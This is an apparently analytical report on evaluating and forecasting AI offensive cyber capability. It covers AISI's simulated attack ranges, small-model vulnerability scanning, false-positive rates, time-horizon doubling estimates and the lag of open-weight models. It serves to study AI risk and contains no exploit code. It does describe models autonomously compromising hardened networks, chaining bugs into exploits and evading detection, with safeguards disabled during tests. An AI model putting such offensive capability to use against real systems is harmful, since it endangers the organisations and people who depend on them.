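AISI's tests show that token limits affect results. It normally limits models to 2.5 million tokens on its shorter tasks. Within that limit, GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt but was less reliable on the sixth. Without the limit, it solved all six every time. On the simulated networks, AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached that limit. *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* (Willison, 2026) reports the writer Drew Breunig's conclusion that defenders will have to use more tokens to find a system's flaws than attackers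 use to exploit them.

Unequal limits on attempts or running time can make one model look better trained than another. The benchmarks behind the Cyber-ECI set different limits, including a single attempt, the best of eight or 16 attempts, and two hours of running time. Extra attempts raise the score of a model that succeeds only occasionally, while a time limit favours a faster one.

AISI gave Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 the same token budget on The Last Ones, so test-time compute can't explain all of Mythos Preview's lead. But a model with five times the active parameters uses about five times as much computation per token. With equal computation, the smaller model would get about five times as many tokens and might close part of the gap. Nobody outside Anthropic can make this adjustment without knowing the models' sizes.

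AISI also found that recent models benefit disproportionately from higher token limits. The interaction here is between a model's strength and how long it can work. Similarly, the larger of Ficek and colleagues' two Nemotron models gained more from repeated attempts at olympiad problems. A test with a large token budget will therefore show a wider gap between strong and weak models than a test with a small one. People who compare only the high-budget scores may attribute the extra gap to size or coding training.

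### GPT-6 Astra and the hardened network

The tests that had distinguished Mythos Preview soon became too easy for later models. Mythos 5 was only modestly better than Mythos Preview, completing 36.7% of runs in attack scenarios designed by Irregular, compared with 29.2% for Mythos Preview and 16.6% for Opus 4.8. Goryachev reports on his personal website that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 100% on ExploitBench, up from 78.5% for its predecessor.

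Astra is the first model OpenAI has placed at its "Critical" cyber level. OpenAI reserves this level for models that can, without human help, either develop working exploits for previously unknown flaws in many well-protected, critical real-world systems, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on AISI's hardest range so far, Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a company doing sensitive research. It has stronger security than The Last Ones, and its designers did not plant a route for an attacker to find. The run counts below come from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, and the medians from Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026).

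| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Astra improves on Sol by much more here than in Irregular's short exercises, where Sol already succeeded 85% to 94% of the time, except on evasion. Short exercises that models nearly always pass may not reveal large differences in their ability to complete a long attack. Forecasters who rely on short exercises may therefore think progress is slowing just before models become able to complete a whole attack.

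Irregular found that Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets, which seems to contradict AISI's result. AISI's test conditions explain much of the difference. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no human defenders were watching the network, and one standard Windows protection was disabled for technical reasons. A configuration error also gave the models better initial access than AISI had intended. On the other hand, Help Net Security notes that a larger budget, a better harness or a human guide could have improved the results. AISI itself called them "a floor, not a ceiling", as quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

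Both Astra models are general-purpose, and OpenAI has disclosed neither their size nor how much coding or security training they had. The results show how fast cyber capability rose within one developer's line of models, but not whether gains in coding caused the rise. Both models solved every run they completed, so cost may be more useful than success rate for comparing such models from now on. GPT-6.2 Astra did the work for about 40% of the other model's price.

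## Field evidence: does finding flaws in real software need a large model?

Mythos Preview's clearest lead in cybersecurity is in exploit development. The evidence on vulnerability discovery comes mainly from companies and open-source projects that have searched real software. Small, cheap models can recognise many flaws when shown the relevant code. More capable models seem to help more with checking suspected flaws and building exploits. Most of the companies that published these results sell security tools, so they have a commercial interest in the answer.

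### AISLE's test of small models

In April 2026 the security company AISLE tested whether much smaller models could recognise flaws that Anthropic had publicised as Mythos Preview's discoveries. *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, by AISLE's founder Stanislav Fort, reports that AISLE gave eight models the function containing each flaw, with some explanation of its context. The models answered a single prompt and had no tools.

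All eight models recognised a 17-year-old flaw in the operating system FreeBSD. They differed sharply on a subtler, 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, and Fort graded their answers from A+ to F. He also gave them a short, harmless piece of code that looks vulnerable. After a reader challenged him, he tested most of the models again on the repaired FreeBSD function, usually three times each.

| Model | FreeBSD flaw recognised | Repaired code judged safe | OpenBSD grade | Harmless code judged safe |
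|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20b (3.6 billion active parameters) | Yes | 0 of 3 | C | Yes |
| GPT-OSS-120b (5.1 billion active) | Yes | 3 of 3 | A+ | No |
| Gemma 4 31B | Yes | 0 of 1 | B+ | No |
| Qwen3 32B | Yes | 2 of 3 | F | 3 of 4 |
| DeepSeek R1 (37 billion active) | Yes | 0 of 3 | B− | Yes |
| Kimi K2 | Yes | 0 of 3 | A− | Yes |
| Codestral 2508 | Yes | 1 of 3 | D | No |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Yes | Not tested | C+ | No |

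Fort concludes that security skill is "jagged", meaning it doesn't rise smoothly with a model's size, generation or price. He thinks a company's lasting advantage comes from the system it builds around a model, and AISLE sells such a system.

The table is weak evidence about size, because nearly all the models differ in family and training too. Only the two GPT-OSS models share a family, and the larger did better on the OpenBSD flaw and the repaired code but worse on the harmless code. Codestral, the only coding-specialised model, had one of the poorest records, but Fort didn't test a general counterpart, so the results don't show what the coding training added.

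### Three objections

Critics in *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found*, an online forum discussion, objected that AISLE had picked out the relevant code in advance, that most models also flagged the repaired version, and that recognising a flaw is much easier than building a working exploit.

Fort accepts that picking out the code made the task easier, and some of his prompts also hinted at what to look for. Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) shows how much picking out the code matters. Semgrep, which sells code scanners, gave five models a simple prompt and ran each model eight times on each flaw. When the models had to search the whole file, they gave the right flaw as their main finding in only 3 of 80 runs. When Semgrep supplied only the relevant function, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro identified the FreeBSD flaw in all 24 runs. Opus 4.6 and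 GPT-5.4 also recognised at least part of the OpenBSD flaw every time, while Gemini always missed it.

In this test, narrowing the search mattered more than using a better model, and a better harness can also narrow the search. The security company Vidoc ran Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 in an open-source coding agent, according to The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*. Vidoc Security's *We reproduced Anthropic's Mythos findings with public models* reports that both reproduced the FreeBSD flaw and one in the encryption library Botan, for under $30 per file. Only Opus 4.6 reproduced the OpenBSD flaw, and both models only partly worked out two others.

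Fort's test does not answer the objection about exploits, because no model built or ran one. He asked the models to explain how someone might use the FreeBSD flaw and found much of their reasoning plausible. He accepts that Mythos Preview may have a real advantage in exploitation, but argues that defenders more often need to find and fix flaws.

### Why false positives matter so much

The six models that Fort tested three times each on the repaired code wrongly called it vulnerable in 12 of 18 runs. False alarms like these can make a scanner useless, because serious flaws are rare.

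Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, ten of which contain a serious flaw, and a scanner flags nine of those ten. The false-positive rate is the share of sound functions the scanner also flags. An expert needs an hour to check each flagged function.

| False-positive rate | False reports | Real flaws reported | Share of reports that are real | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two thirds | 6,660 | 9 | 0.1% | 6,669 hours |
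| 5% | 500 | 9 | 1.8% | 509 hours |
| 0.1% | 10 | 9 | 47% | 19 hours |

A low false-positive rate can matter more than a high detection rate. A scanner that caught five of the ten flaws, with a false-positive rate of 0.1%, would require three hours of checking for each real flaw it found. One that caught all ten, with a false-positive rate of 5%, would require 51 hours.

The false-alarm rate of two thirds probably overestimates the rate on ordinary code, because the repaired function still closely resembles a flawed one. But even at a rate of 5%, false alarms would far outnumber real flaws.

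Repeating the scan can help if the mistakes vary from run to run. If errors were independent across five runs, reporting only the functions that at least three runs flagged would cut a 5% false-positive rate to about 0.1%. Voting doesn't remove mistakes that recur in every run, though, and GPT-OSS-20b, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek R1 all misjudged the repaired code every time.

### Letting the system search and check

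AISLE replies that the system around the model should do the searching and checking. In *System Over Model*, Fort tested this with a simple scanner that goes through every file in a codebase. A model writes a short security briefing on each file, then looks for flaws. It reviews each suspected flaw in several rounds and can search the rest of the code for evidence.

Fort first ran the scanner on files with known flaws. Of his results, those for the three versions of GPT-5.4 come closest to a comparison of model sizes, although OpenAI doesn't disclose how large the versions are or whether their training differed.

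| Model | Input price per million tokens | FreeBSD flaw found | OpenSSL flaw found | Repaired FreeBSD code passed as safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | $0.20 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | $0.75 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| GPT-5.4 | $2.50 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The full model was more reliable, but nano costs about a twelfth as much. If nano really finds the OpenSSL flaw in a third of independent runs, 12 runs would have a 99% chance of finding it at least once, for about the price of one run of the full model. Each extra run would also add false reports, which the last column doesn't count because it records only whether the scanner reported the flaw that FreeBSD had already repaired.

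GPT-OSS-20b misjudged the repaired function every time in the first test, but with the scanner it passed the repaired file as safe in all three runs. The checking stage can therefore correct some of a small model's mistakes.

Fort then used GPT-5.4 nano to scan the whole FreeBSD kernel, about 35,000 files. Hundreds of findings passed the automatic checks, but many were wrong. His team reviewed the 30 to 40 highest-ranked ones with the help of coding assistants and reported several real bugs. A FreeBSD maintainer confirmed one, and the project's security team began investigating another, about 26 years old. The model use for all of these experiments cost under $100, excluding the reviewers' time. The scanner reliably detected only a handful of 15 flaws that AISLE had previously found in OpenSSL, and some of the others were not detected by any model.

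An outside researcher, clearbluejar, reran the scanner on about 50 FreeBSD files, including the one with the publicised flaw. *System Over Model, Tested* reports that the scanner produced 30 findings with Gemma 4 31B. Only one was a real defect, and it wasn't the publicised flaw. With GPT-OSS-20b, the scanner detected the publicised flaw but dropped it during checking.

Both misses were partly bad luck. Gemma found the flaw in all 17 repeat scans of that file, and GPT-OSS-20b's finding survived checking in 11 of 14 further attempts. The false reports were harder to get rid of, so clearbluejar added a stage in which the same model had to show that an attacker could reach the suspected flaw. This cut Gemma's findings from 30 to 5 and GPT-OSS-20b's from 21 to 4, without any further training. When clearbluejar fed in the publicised flaw separately, the new stage kept it.

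### More published vulnerabilities

Counts of newly published vulnerabilities suggest that Mythos Preview's release had a large effect. Epoch AI found that the number of vulnerabilities rated high or critical at 21 organisations was about 2.4 times the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 3.6 times the baseline in May.

Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million in free credits to this work, so organisations were searching much harder than before. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with a similar budget. To separate the effect of a better model from the effect of more searching, someone would have to run an older model on the same code with the same harness and spending.

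Accounts from Anthropic's partners are favourable but don't settle the question. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, judged Mythos Preview to be as capable as elite security researchers, although the model found no new kinds of flaw. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, said that leading models had done a year's worth of penetration testing (authorised attacks that look for weaknesses) in under three weeks. It was also using OpenAI's models, so the result can't be attributed to Mythos Preview alone. Epoch AI notes that the partners received free credits and aren't neutral.

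Anthropic also used Mythos Preview to search 281 open-source projects and found 23,019 possible vulnerabilities. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026) reports that outside firms had reviewed 1,900 of them and judged 90.8% of those real. By 22 May, the projects had made only 97 fixes. Anthropic attributes the backlog to a shortage of people to check the findings, so even an accurate scanner can find flaws faster than maintainers can deal with them.

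The 90.8% figure is far better than one real defect in 30, but it covers only the findings that outsiders reviewed. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* argues that nobody can judge whether Anthropic's published examples are representative without knowing the false-alarm rate of the model's unfiltered output.

### A year of scanning curl

The results from curl, a widely used program for transferring data, looked much less impressive at first. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026) describes a scan of about 178,000 lines of code in May, in which Mythos reported five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. The curl team, which Stenberg leads, accepted one as a low-severity vulnerability and judged three to be false positives and one to be an ordinary bug. Stenberg saw no evidence that Mythos was much better than the AI tools he had already used, which had led to 200 to 300 bug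 fixes over the previous eight to ten months.

The easy flaws had therefore mostly gone before Mythos arrived, but later searches showed that many others remained.

| Date in 2026 | Who searched | Result |
|---|---|---|
| May | Mythos, one scan | 1 low-severity vulnerability |
| June release | All reporters | 18 vulnerabilities, 6 of them from AISLE |
| August | Mythos and OpenAI's Codex Security | Nothing further |
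| August | AISLE | 29 reports, including 6 low-severity vulnerabilities |
| October release | All reporters | 22 vulnerabilities, 1 of them high-severity |
| November | Anthropic's OSS Scanner | 45 reports, including 5 low-severity vulnerabilities |

According to AISLE (2026), researchers using Anthropic's and OpenAI's models found one vulnerability each for the June release. Fort (2026), in *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero*, gives the August results and credits AISLE's specialised system. Its success shows that a different system can find flaws that Mythos missed, but AISLE doesn't say which models it used or how much it spent, so we can't tell whether a small model would have been enough. Stenberg (2026) doesn't say how the high-severity flaw in the October release was found.

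The November scan also shows how much an accuracy figure depends on what counts as a success. *curl on OSS-Scanner* reports that 41 of the 45 findings (91%) identified a genuine problem. Five of the 45 (11%) were vulnerabilities, and the other 36 genuine problems were ordinary bugs. The curl team had recently raised its threshold for calling a bug a vulnerability, which lowered the 11% figure. By November, the team had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026. Stenberg doesn't know which model Anthropic's scanner uses.

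### Which stages reward a more capable model

Recognising a flaw often doesn't require a leading model if the model is given the right piece of code. AISLE's *Attackers Are Using AI to Find Vulnerabilities in Your Code* describes a test of small, cheap models on 95 flaws that AISLE had discovered. Given the right file, the best of these models found 68%, while the best conventional scanner found 12.1%. The OpenSSL results suggest that a more capable model still helps with subtle flaws.

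Finding flaws in a large codebase seems to depend more on thorough coverage, repeated runs and a good harness than on model size. Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* ranked 17 set-ups by the share of known flaws they found in one class of web flaw, and Mythos came 15th. An open-weight model did better for $4.29 a run, and purpose-built harnesses did far better than models without one. The ranking is a rough guide, because Semgrep sells one of those harnesses and scored Mythos by a different method, and Mythos was also searching for many other kinds of flaw.

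A capable model and a good harness can partly replace each other when checking whether reported flaws are real. Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview's main practical advantages in discovery are fewer false positives and better judgement of severity. It links the low false-positive rate to the model's skill at writing exploits, because a working exploit proves that a flaw is real. clearbluejar's extra stage achieved some of the same filtering with small models. Semgrep warns that keeping only findings with a working exploit would discard real flaws that the model failed to exploit.

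The case for a more capable model is strongest in exploit development. On Anthropic's private test of finding flaws in open-source projects, Opus 4.8 triggered a crash 61.5% of the time and Mythos Preview 76.7%, a fairly modest gap. Mythos Preview had a far larger lead over Opus 4.6 in building working exploits in Anthropic's Firefox test. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, saw in its own work that earlier models found and described interesting bugs but didn't combine them, while Mythos Preview could turn several minor bugs into one serious exploit.

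This advantage could come from Mythos Preview's training as much as from its size. Fort expects the gap to narrow once smaller models have tools and can test their own work, but he didn't try this in either of his April experiments.

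## What the evidence means for forecasts of cyber capability

A forecaster can extrapolate from past cyber results without knowing why Claude Mythos Preview was so good at building exploits, but the reason affects how far to trust the extrapolation. A gain from one round of specialised training may not recur, while a gain from size and specialisation reinforcing each other should grow as developers build larger models. The evidence supports allowing for sudden jumps in cyber capability, but not adding a boost for larger models to the central forecast.

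### Three ways to forecast

The simplest way to forecast cyber capability is to plot the best result at each date, fit a curve and extend it. This needs no theory of why models improve, but it assumes that whatever drove past progress will continue at the same pace. If the interaction claim is true, specialisation adds more as models grow, so progress should speed up and the forecast will be too low. If the claim is false and the latest rise came from one round of security training, fitting a steeper curve through that rise will make the forecast too high.

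Another method predicts cyber results from a general index, as Pimpale and colleagues did for Cybench. General indices draw on more benchmarks than cyber ones, so their trends should be steadier. The method assumes that models with the same general ability have the same cyber skill. If specialisation helps larger models more, the most advanced models will exceed the forecast. Even if it doesn't, the forecast can be wrong because one developer may do more security training than the others. On Naam's reading, Mythos Preview was close to the general trend, yet Epoch AI put it about seven months ahead in cyber, a lead that a forecast from the general index would have missed.

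A forecaster could instead model size, coding specialisation and cyber training separately, by adding a term to the earlier formula for coding scores:

score = a + b × S + c × K + d × S × K + e × X

S is the logarithm of model size, K is the amount of coding training and X is the amount of security training. The interaction, d, is positive if the claim is true and zero if it is false, so the formula can represent either case. Unlike a trend line, the formula also lets forecasters estimate the effects of specific changes, such as a developer doubling its security training without building a larger model.

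Leading developers don't disclose S, K or X, and they have probably increased all three together. A forecaster who estimates d from experiments on small models may be less accurate than one who extends the trend. If the estimate of d is too high, the forecast error grows as model size increases.

The separate term for security training matters because coding skill doesn't guarantee every kind of cyber skill. According to Irregular's *Model Evaluation*, OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.3-Codex was strong on well-defined tasks such as explaining vulnerabilities, but weak at long-range planning, adapting to a changing situation and avoiding detection. It completed none of Irregular's longer attack scenarios. A forecast based only on its coding scores would probably have overestimated its performance in those scenarios.

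### How fast cyber time horizons are growing

Most of the direct forecasts of cyber capability use time horizons. AISI's tasks involve finding and exploiting weaknesses in small, self-contained systems. AISI estimates how long each task would take a human expert, then calculates a model's time horizon, which is the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had a horizon of 16 minutes with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task.

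In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months for the period since reasoning models appeared in late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. AISI said in May that it was too early to tell whether these results were an isolated break or part of a new, faster trend.

The February estimate stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model is left out. This range understates the uncertainty, since AISI's own figure had fallen by about 40% in three months. All the models also attempted the same tasks, so an unrepresentative set would distort every result. Only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. AISI timed experts on just over a third of its tasks and relied on their estimates for the rest.

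Mythos Preview solved the six longest tasks on every attempt, so the tasks can no longer measure how far its horizon extends. Without the token limit, success rates are too high for AISI to calculate a horizon at all.

Other researchers have found similar growth rates with different tasks. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a study by the AI safety firm Lyptus Research that used 291 tasks and the help of ten security professionals. A year earlier, Peters's *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* (2025) applied METR's method to five sets of cyber tasks.

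| Estimate | Success rate | Models covered | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peters, July 2025 | 50% | Released over about five years | About 5 months |
| AISI, November 2025 | 50% and 80% | Best models at each date | 8 months |
| AISI, February 2026 | 80% | Since late 2024 | 4.7 months |
| Lyptus Research, 2026 | 50% | Since 2019 | 9.8 months |
| Lyptus Research, 2026 | 50% | Since 2024 | 5.7 months |

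The horizons are much harder to compare than their growth rates. Peters estimated a horizon of six minutes for the best models of mid-2025, while Lyptus estimated about three hours for the best models of February 2026. If the two figures were comparable, horizons would have doubled about every six weeks, far faster than either study found. Most of the gap must come from differences in the tasks and in how the researchers ran the models.

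The token limit alone can greatly change a model's measured horizon. Lyptus measured a horizon of 3.1 hours for GPT-5.3-Codex with two million tokens and 10.5 hours with ten million. At a doubling time of 5.7 months, that increase equals about ten months of progress. A forecast that doesn't state a token limit could therefore be wrong by most of a year, even if it accounts correctly for model size and specialisation.

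AISI also used METR's results on software tasks to calculate a doubling time of 4.2 months since late 2024. Before Mythos Preview, cyber and software horizons were therefore growing at similar rates. The transfer claim predicts this, but a general improvement in reasoning and persistence would also produce it.

The Zero Energy results that AISI published in December can't extend the horizon series. Models went from failing every attempt at that simulated network to solving it in every completed run, which shows that capability has risen past some level, but not by how much. The Jakarta Post reports that AISI nevertheless called progress since April "striking" and saw no evidence that the acceleration would slow.

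### A single jump or a faster trend?

A one-off jump and a faster trend lead to similar forecasts at first but very different ones later. Suppose three forecasters start from the same time horizon. The first expects it to double every 8 months, the second expects the same doubling time plus a one-off lead of 7 months, and the third expects it to double every 4.7 months. The table shows each forecast as a multiple of the starting horizon.

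| Time from start | Doubling every 8 months | Doubling every 8 months, plus a 7-month lead | Doubling every 4.7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.7 | 3.1 | 2.4 |
| 1 year | 2.8 | 5.2 | 5.9 |
| 2 years | 8.0 | 14.7 | 34.4 |

This is only an illustration, because the 7-month lead comes from Epoch AI's index of cyber benchmarks, not from time horizons. Epoch AI's 90% interval for that lead is also wide, at 3 to 13 months. Across that interval, the forecast with a one-off lead runs from 3.7 to 8.7 after a year, a range that includes the 5.9 from the faster trend.

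The two higher forecasts cross after about ten months. A forecaster who checks a single result around then can't tell which was right, however precise the measurement. The gaps between later models are more informative. If a jump caused the lead, horizons should go back to doubling every 8 months from the new, higher level.

The two higher forecasts are similar enough over one year that someone planning cyber defences could use either. The choice matters a great deal over two years, when a starting horizon of one hour grows to about 15 hours with the one-off lead and about 34 with the faster trend.

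Repeated jumps can also add up to a faster trend. If developers found a new 7-month gain every year, each calendar year would bring 19 months of progress at the old rate. The horizon would then double every 5.1 months on average, close to AISI's February estimate. This could happen even if specialisation did not help larger models more, so a sustained rise in the growth rate is weak evidence that it does.

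### How much could an interaction speed up the trend?

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) sets out a simple link between scaling laws and time horizons. Suppose a task takes n steps, and a model has the same small chance ε of failing at each one. It finishes the task with probability (1 − ε)^n. If q is the required success rate, the longest task it can manage has

n = ln q / ln(1 − ε) ≈ ln(1/q) / ε

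If any mistake fails the task, a model with an error rate of 1% per step has a 50% chance of completing a task of 69 steps. Halving the error rate to 0.5% doubles this horizon to 138 steps. Error rates typically fall as a power of compute, so if compute grows exponentially, the horizon does too. Real tasks fit this calculation less closely, because a model can notice and correct a mistake.

Under the multiplier claim, specialisation raises the horizon once, and growth then continues at the old rate. The multiplier instead rises with compute (C) under the interaction claim. If it rises as C^k, effective compute grows as C^(1+k), and the doubling time shrinks by a factor of 1 + k.

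An interaction alone could cut the doubling time from 8 months to 4.7 only if the multiplier increased about fivefold with every tenfold increase in compute (k of about 0.7).

None of the coding experiments produced anything close to this. In the experiment by Hamidieh and colleagues, the more favourable calculation of the multiplier gave 2.1 for the small model and 2.8 for one trained with 8.3 times as much compute. This implies a k of about 0.14, which would shorten an 8-month doubling time to about 7 months. The other calculation gave no increase.

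Those models had at most 150 million parameters, and the experiment measured how well they predicted code, so the estimate is a rough guide to cyber skill in leading models. Reinforcement learning could produce a stronger interaction, but in Tan and colleagues' mathematics experiments, the advantage of larger models was already levelling off at 72 billion parameters. A forecaster could reasonably include a faster trend caused by an interaction as one possibility, but would need better evidence to make it the main forecast.

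### How far open-weight models trail

Open-weight models matter for these forecasts because anyone can retrain them and their developers can't withdraw them after release. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, estimated that the best open-weight models trailed leading closed models by 4 to 7 months. AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

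The estimate depends on the type of test. On 70 short cyber tasks, the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2, released in June, matched Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On simulated networks, it got only about as far as Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months before GLM-5.2. Another open-weight model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched Opus 4.5 on the short tasks but fell behind the weaker Sonnet 4.5 on one of the networks. AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it has few networks to test on.

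The lag between open-weight and closed models can shrink without open-weight models becoming relatively stronger. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every 8 months, a lag of 6 to 10 months means that leading closed models can complete tasks 1.7 to 2.4 times as long. With a doubling time of 4.7 months, a lag of 4 to 7 months means tasks 1.8 to 2.8 times as long. On those figures, open-weight models are no closer in ability, and the lag is shorter only because the field is moving faster. But if closed models were already doubling every 4.7 months during 2025, the earlier lag of 6 to 10 months meant tasks 2.4 to 4.4 times as long, and open-weight models have caught up somewhat.

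AISI cautions that its estimate doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Some evidence on this comes from Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI, compared Kimi K3 with GLM-5.2 and leading US models. The US average on ExploitBench comes from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

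| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, overall score | 24% | 32% | 76.2% |
| ExploitBench, full control for 41 flaws | | 0 | 20 |
| The Last Ones, steps completed out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in one of its ten attempts, which no model had done before April. It was much further behind in exploit development, the skill in which Mythos Preview had made its clearest advance. Moonshot released Kimi K3 about three months after Anthropic gave its partners access to Mythos Preview, so these results don't contradict a lag of 4 to 7 months.

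A modest amount of specialised training could shorten that lag considerably. If it doubled an open-weight model's time horizon, and leading models' horizons double every 4.7 months, the lag would shrink by 4.7 months, to at most a little over two. AISI tested the models as their developers had released them, without trying to improve their performance, and thinks it slightly underestimated what they could do. The time until someone has a capable open-weight model could therefore be shorter than the lag between releases.

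The lag would stay the same, however, if closed developers had already gained as much from similar training. It would grow if specialisation helped larger models more and the closed models were larger. In the closest experiment, Ficek and colleagues' tests on contest programming, the smaller Nemotron model gained far more from worked examples than the larger one, which favours the followers.

Trailing developers may still find it easier to catch up on short tasks than on long attacks. They can cheaply train a model on another model's solutions, which is called distillation, but the resulting model may struggle on tasks with few good examples. The Decoder suggests that distillation may help explain why Kimi K3 is so far behind in exploit development. AISI also found a shorter lag on narrow tasks than on simulated networks, which fits this pattern.

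Price matters as well as skill. AISI estimated that a 100-million-token run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. For the price of one Opus run, an attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek's model. The extra attempts help if the model sometimes succeeds, but not if it always gets stuck at the same step.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has already used the lag in a forecast. It expects open-weight models to reach the cyber capabilities of OpenAI's Astra models during 2027, Help Net Security reports. Adding AISI's lag of 4 to 7 months to GPT-6 Astra's release date gives January to April 2027. That calculation assumes open-weight developers can match a jump in capability as quickly as they matched earlier, steadier progress.

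### How published forecasts have fared

Anthropic overestimated how long its competitors would take to catch up with Mythos Preview. When it announced the model, it estimated that another company would need 6 to 18 months to release one with similar cyber capabilities. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported within a month that GPT-5.5 had completed The Last Ones in 2 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for Mythos Preview. That comparison used the early Mythos checkpoint, and the version that Anthropic gave its partners was well ahead of GPT-5.5 in exploit development. But OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached the top score on ExploitBench in September, five months after the announcement, so the estimate was slightly too long even for exploit development.

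AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve its Zero Energy test, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The network had taken five months to build, but both Astra models solved it the first time AISI used it. AISI's chief executive said AISI had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer" (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*). The configuration error that gave the models better access than AISI intended may have helped them, so the result doesn't show exactly how wrong the prediction was.

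Predictions based on general ability can also be too high. In February 2025, Pimpale and colleagues forecast that the best-equipped agents would solve 87% of SWE-bench Verified by the start of 2026, but the best published score by then was 80.9%. Faulty tasks, which may limit scores to about 84%, could explain the shortfall. Forecasters of benchmark scores therefore have to predict the benchmark's limits as well as the models' ability.

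The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027* is the best-known forecast that assumes coding will improve faster than other skills. In the scenario, companies focus on coding because it speeds up their own research, and a model trained this way becomes a good hacker in late 2025. Leading models did become strong at cyber tasks around then or within a few months, depending on what counts as a good hacker. This supports the scenario's timing more than its explanation, because nobody outside the companies can tell how much of the skill came from coding training.

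Official forecasts are usually less specific. In May 2025 the NCSC predicted that by 2027 AI tools would make attackers better at exploiting known vulnerabilities. Mythos Preview's results on exploit development are consistent with this, but the NCSC did not say how much better attackers would become, so almost any improvement would have confirmed the forecast.

techUK's *NCSC Annual Review*, an industry body's summary of NCSC's report of November 2026, gives a prediction that is easier to check. By 2028, NCSC expects, attackers will probably have used AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on the UK's critical infrastructure. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) also considers it "highly likely" that AI will increase the speed and scale of hostile operations, while leaving attackers' goals much the same.

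Findings about present capabilities can go out of date as quickly as forecasts. In June, the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that assumptions about cyber risk could become outdated within months, according to Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026).

A study by the research organisation RAND found no statistically significant benefit when people used the AI tools of 2025 on a set of hacking exercises. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, tried the same exercises with Claude Sonnet and Opus 4.6 working as agents. The models solved every one in under an hour with little guidance. The later test gave the AI much more of the work, so better models account for only part of the change.

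### From tests to attacks on defended systems

Forecasts of test results do not predict whether real attacks will succeed. Zero Energy is the most realistic of AISI's published ranges, but it is a small, entirely on-premises network. Help Net Security notes that the range has no real users, no cloud identity services and none of the old, untidy systems most organisations accumulate. The models also had one narrow goal.

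Some of these differences make the test easier than reality and others make it harder. No defenders were watching, so the models didn't need to hide. But a real network with neglected systems may offer an attacker more ways in. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy technology chief, said the simulated network may be more secure than many live ones. He said the result doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation or evade a capable security team, but he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of UK company networks on their own.

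An attack can fail even when the attacker has an excellent model. Mathur reports that, according to AISI, a real attacker would also have to get past the model's safeguards, gain initial access to the network, and avoid or outpace its defenders. These obstacles limit how much better test results would raise the success rate of attacks. Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker gets into 20% of the networks it targets and avoids detection in half of those. If the model then completes 30% of the remaining attacks, the overall success rate is 3%. A model that completed all of them would raise the rate to 10%, and any further increase would have to come from better access or better evasion.

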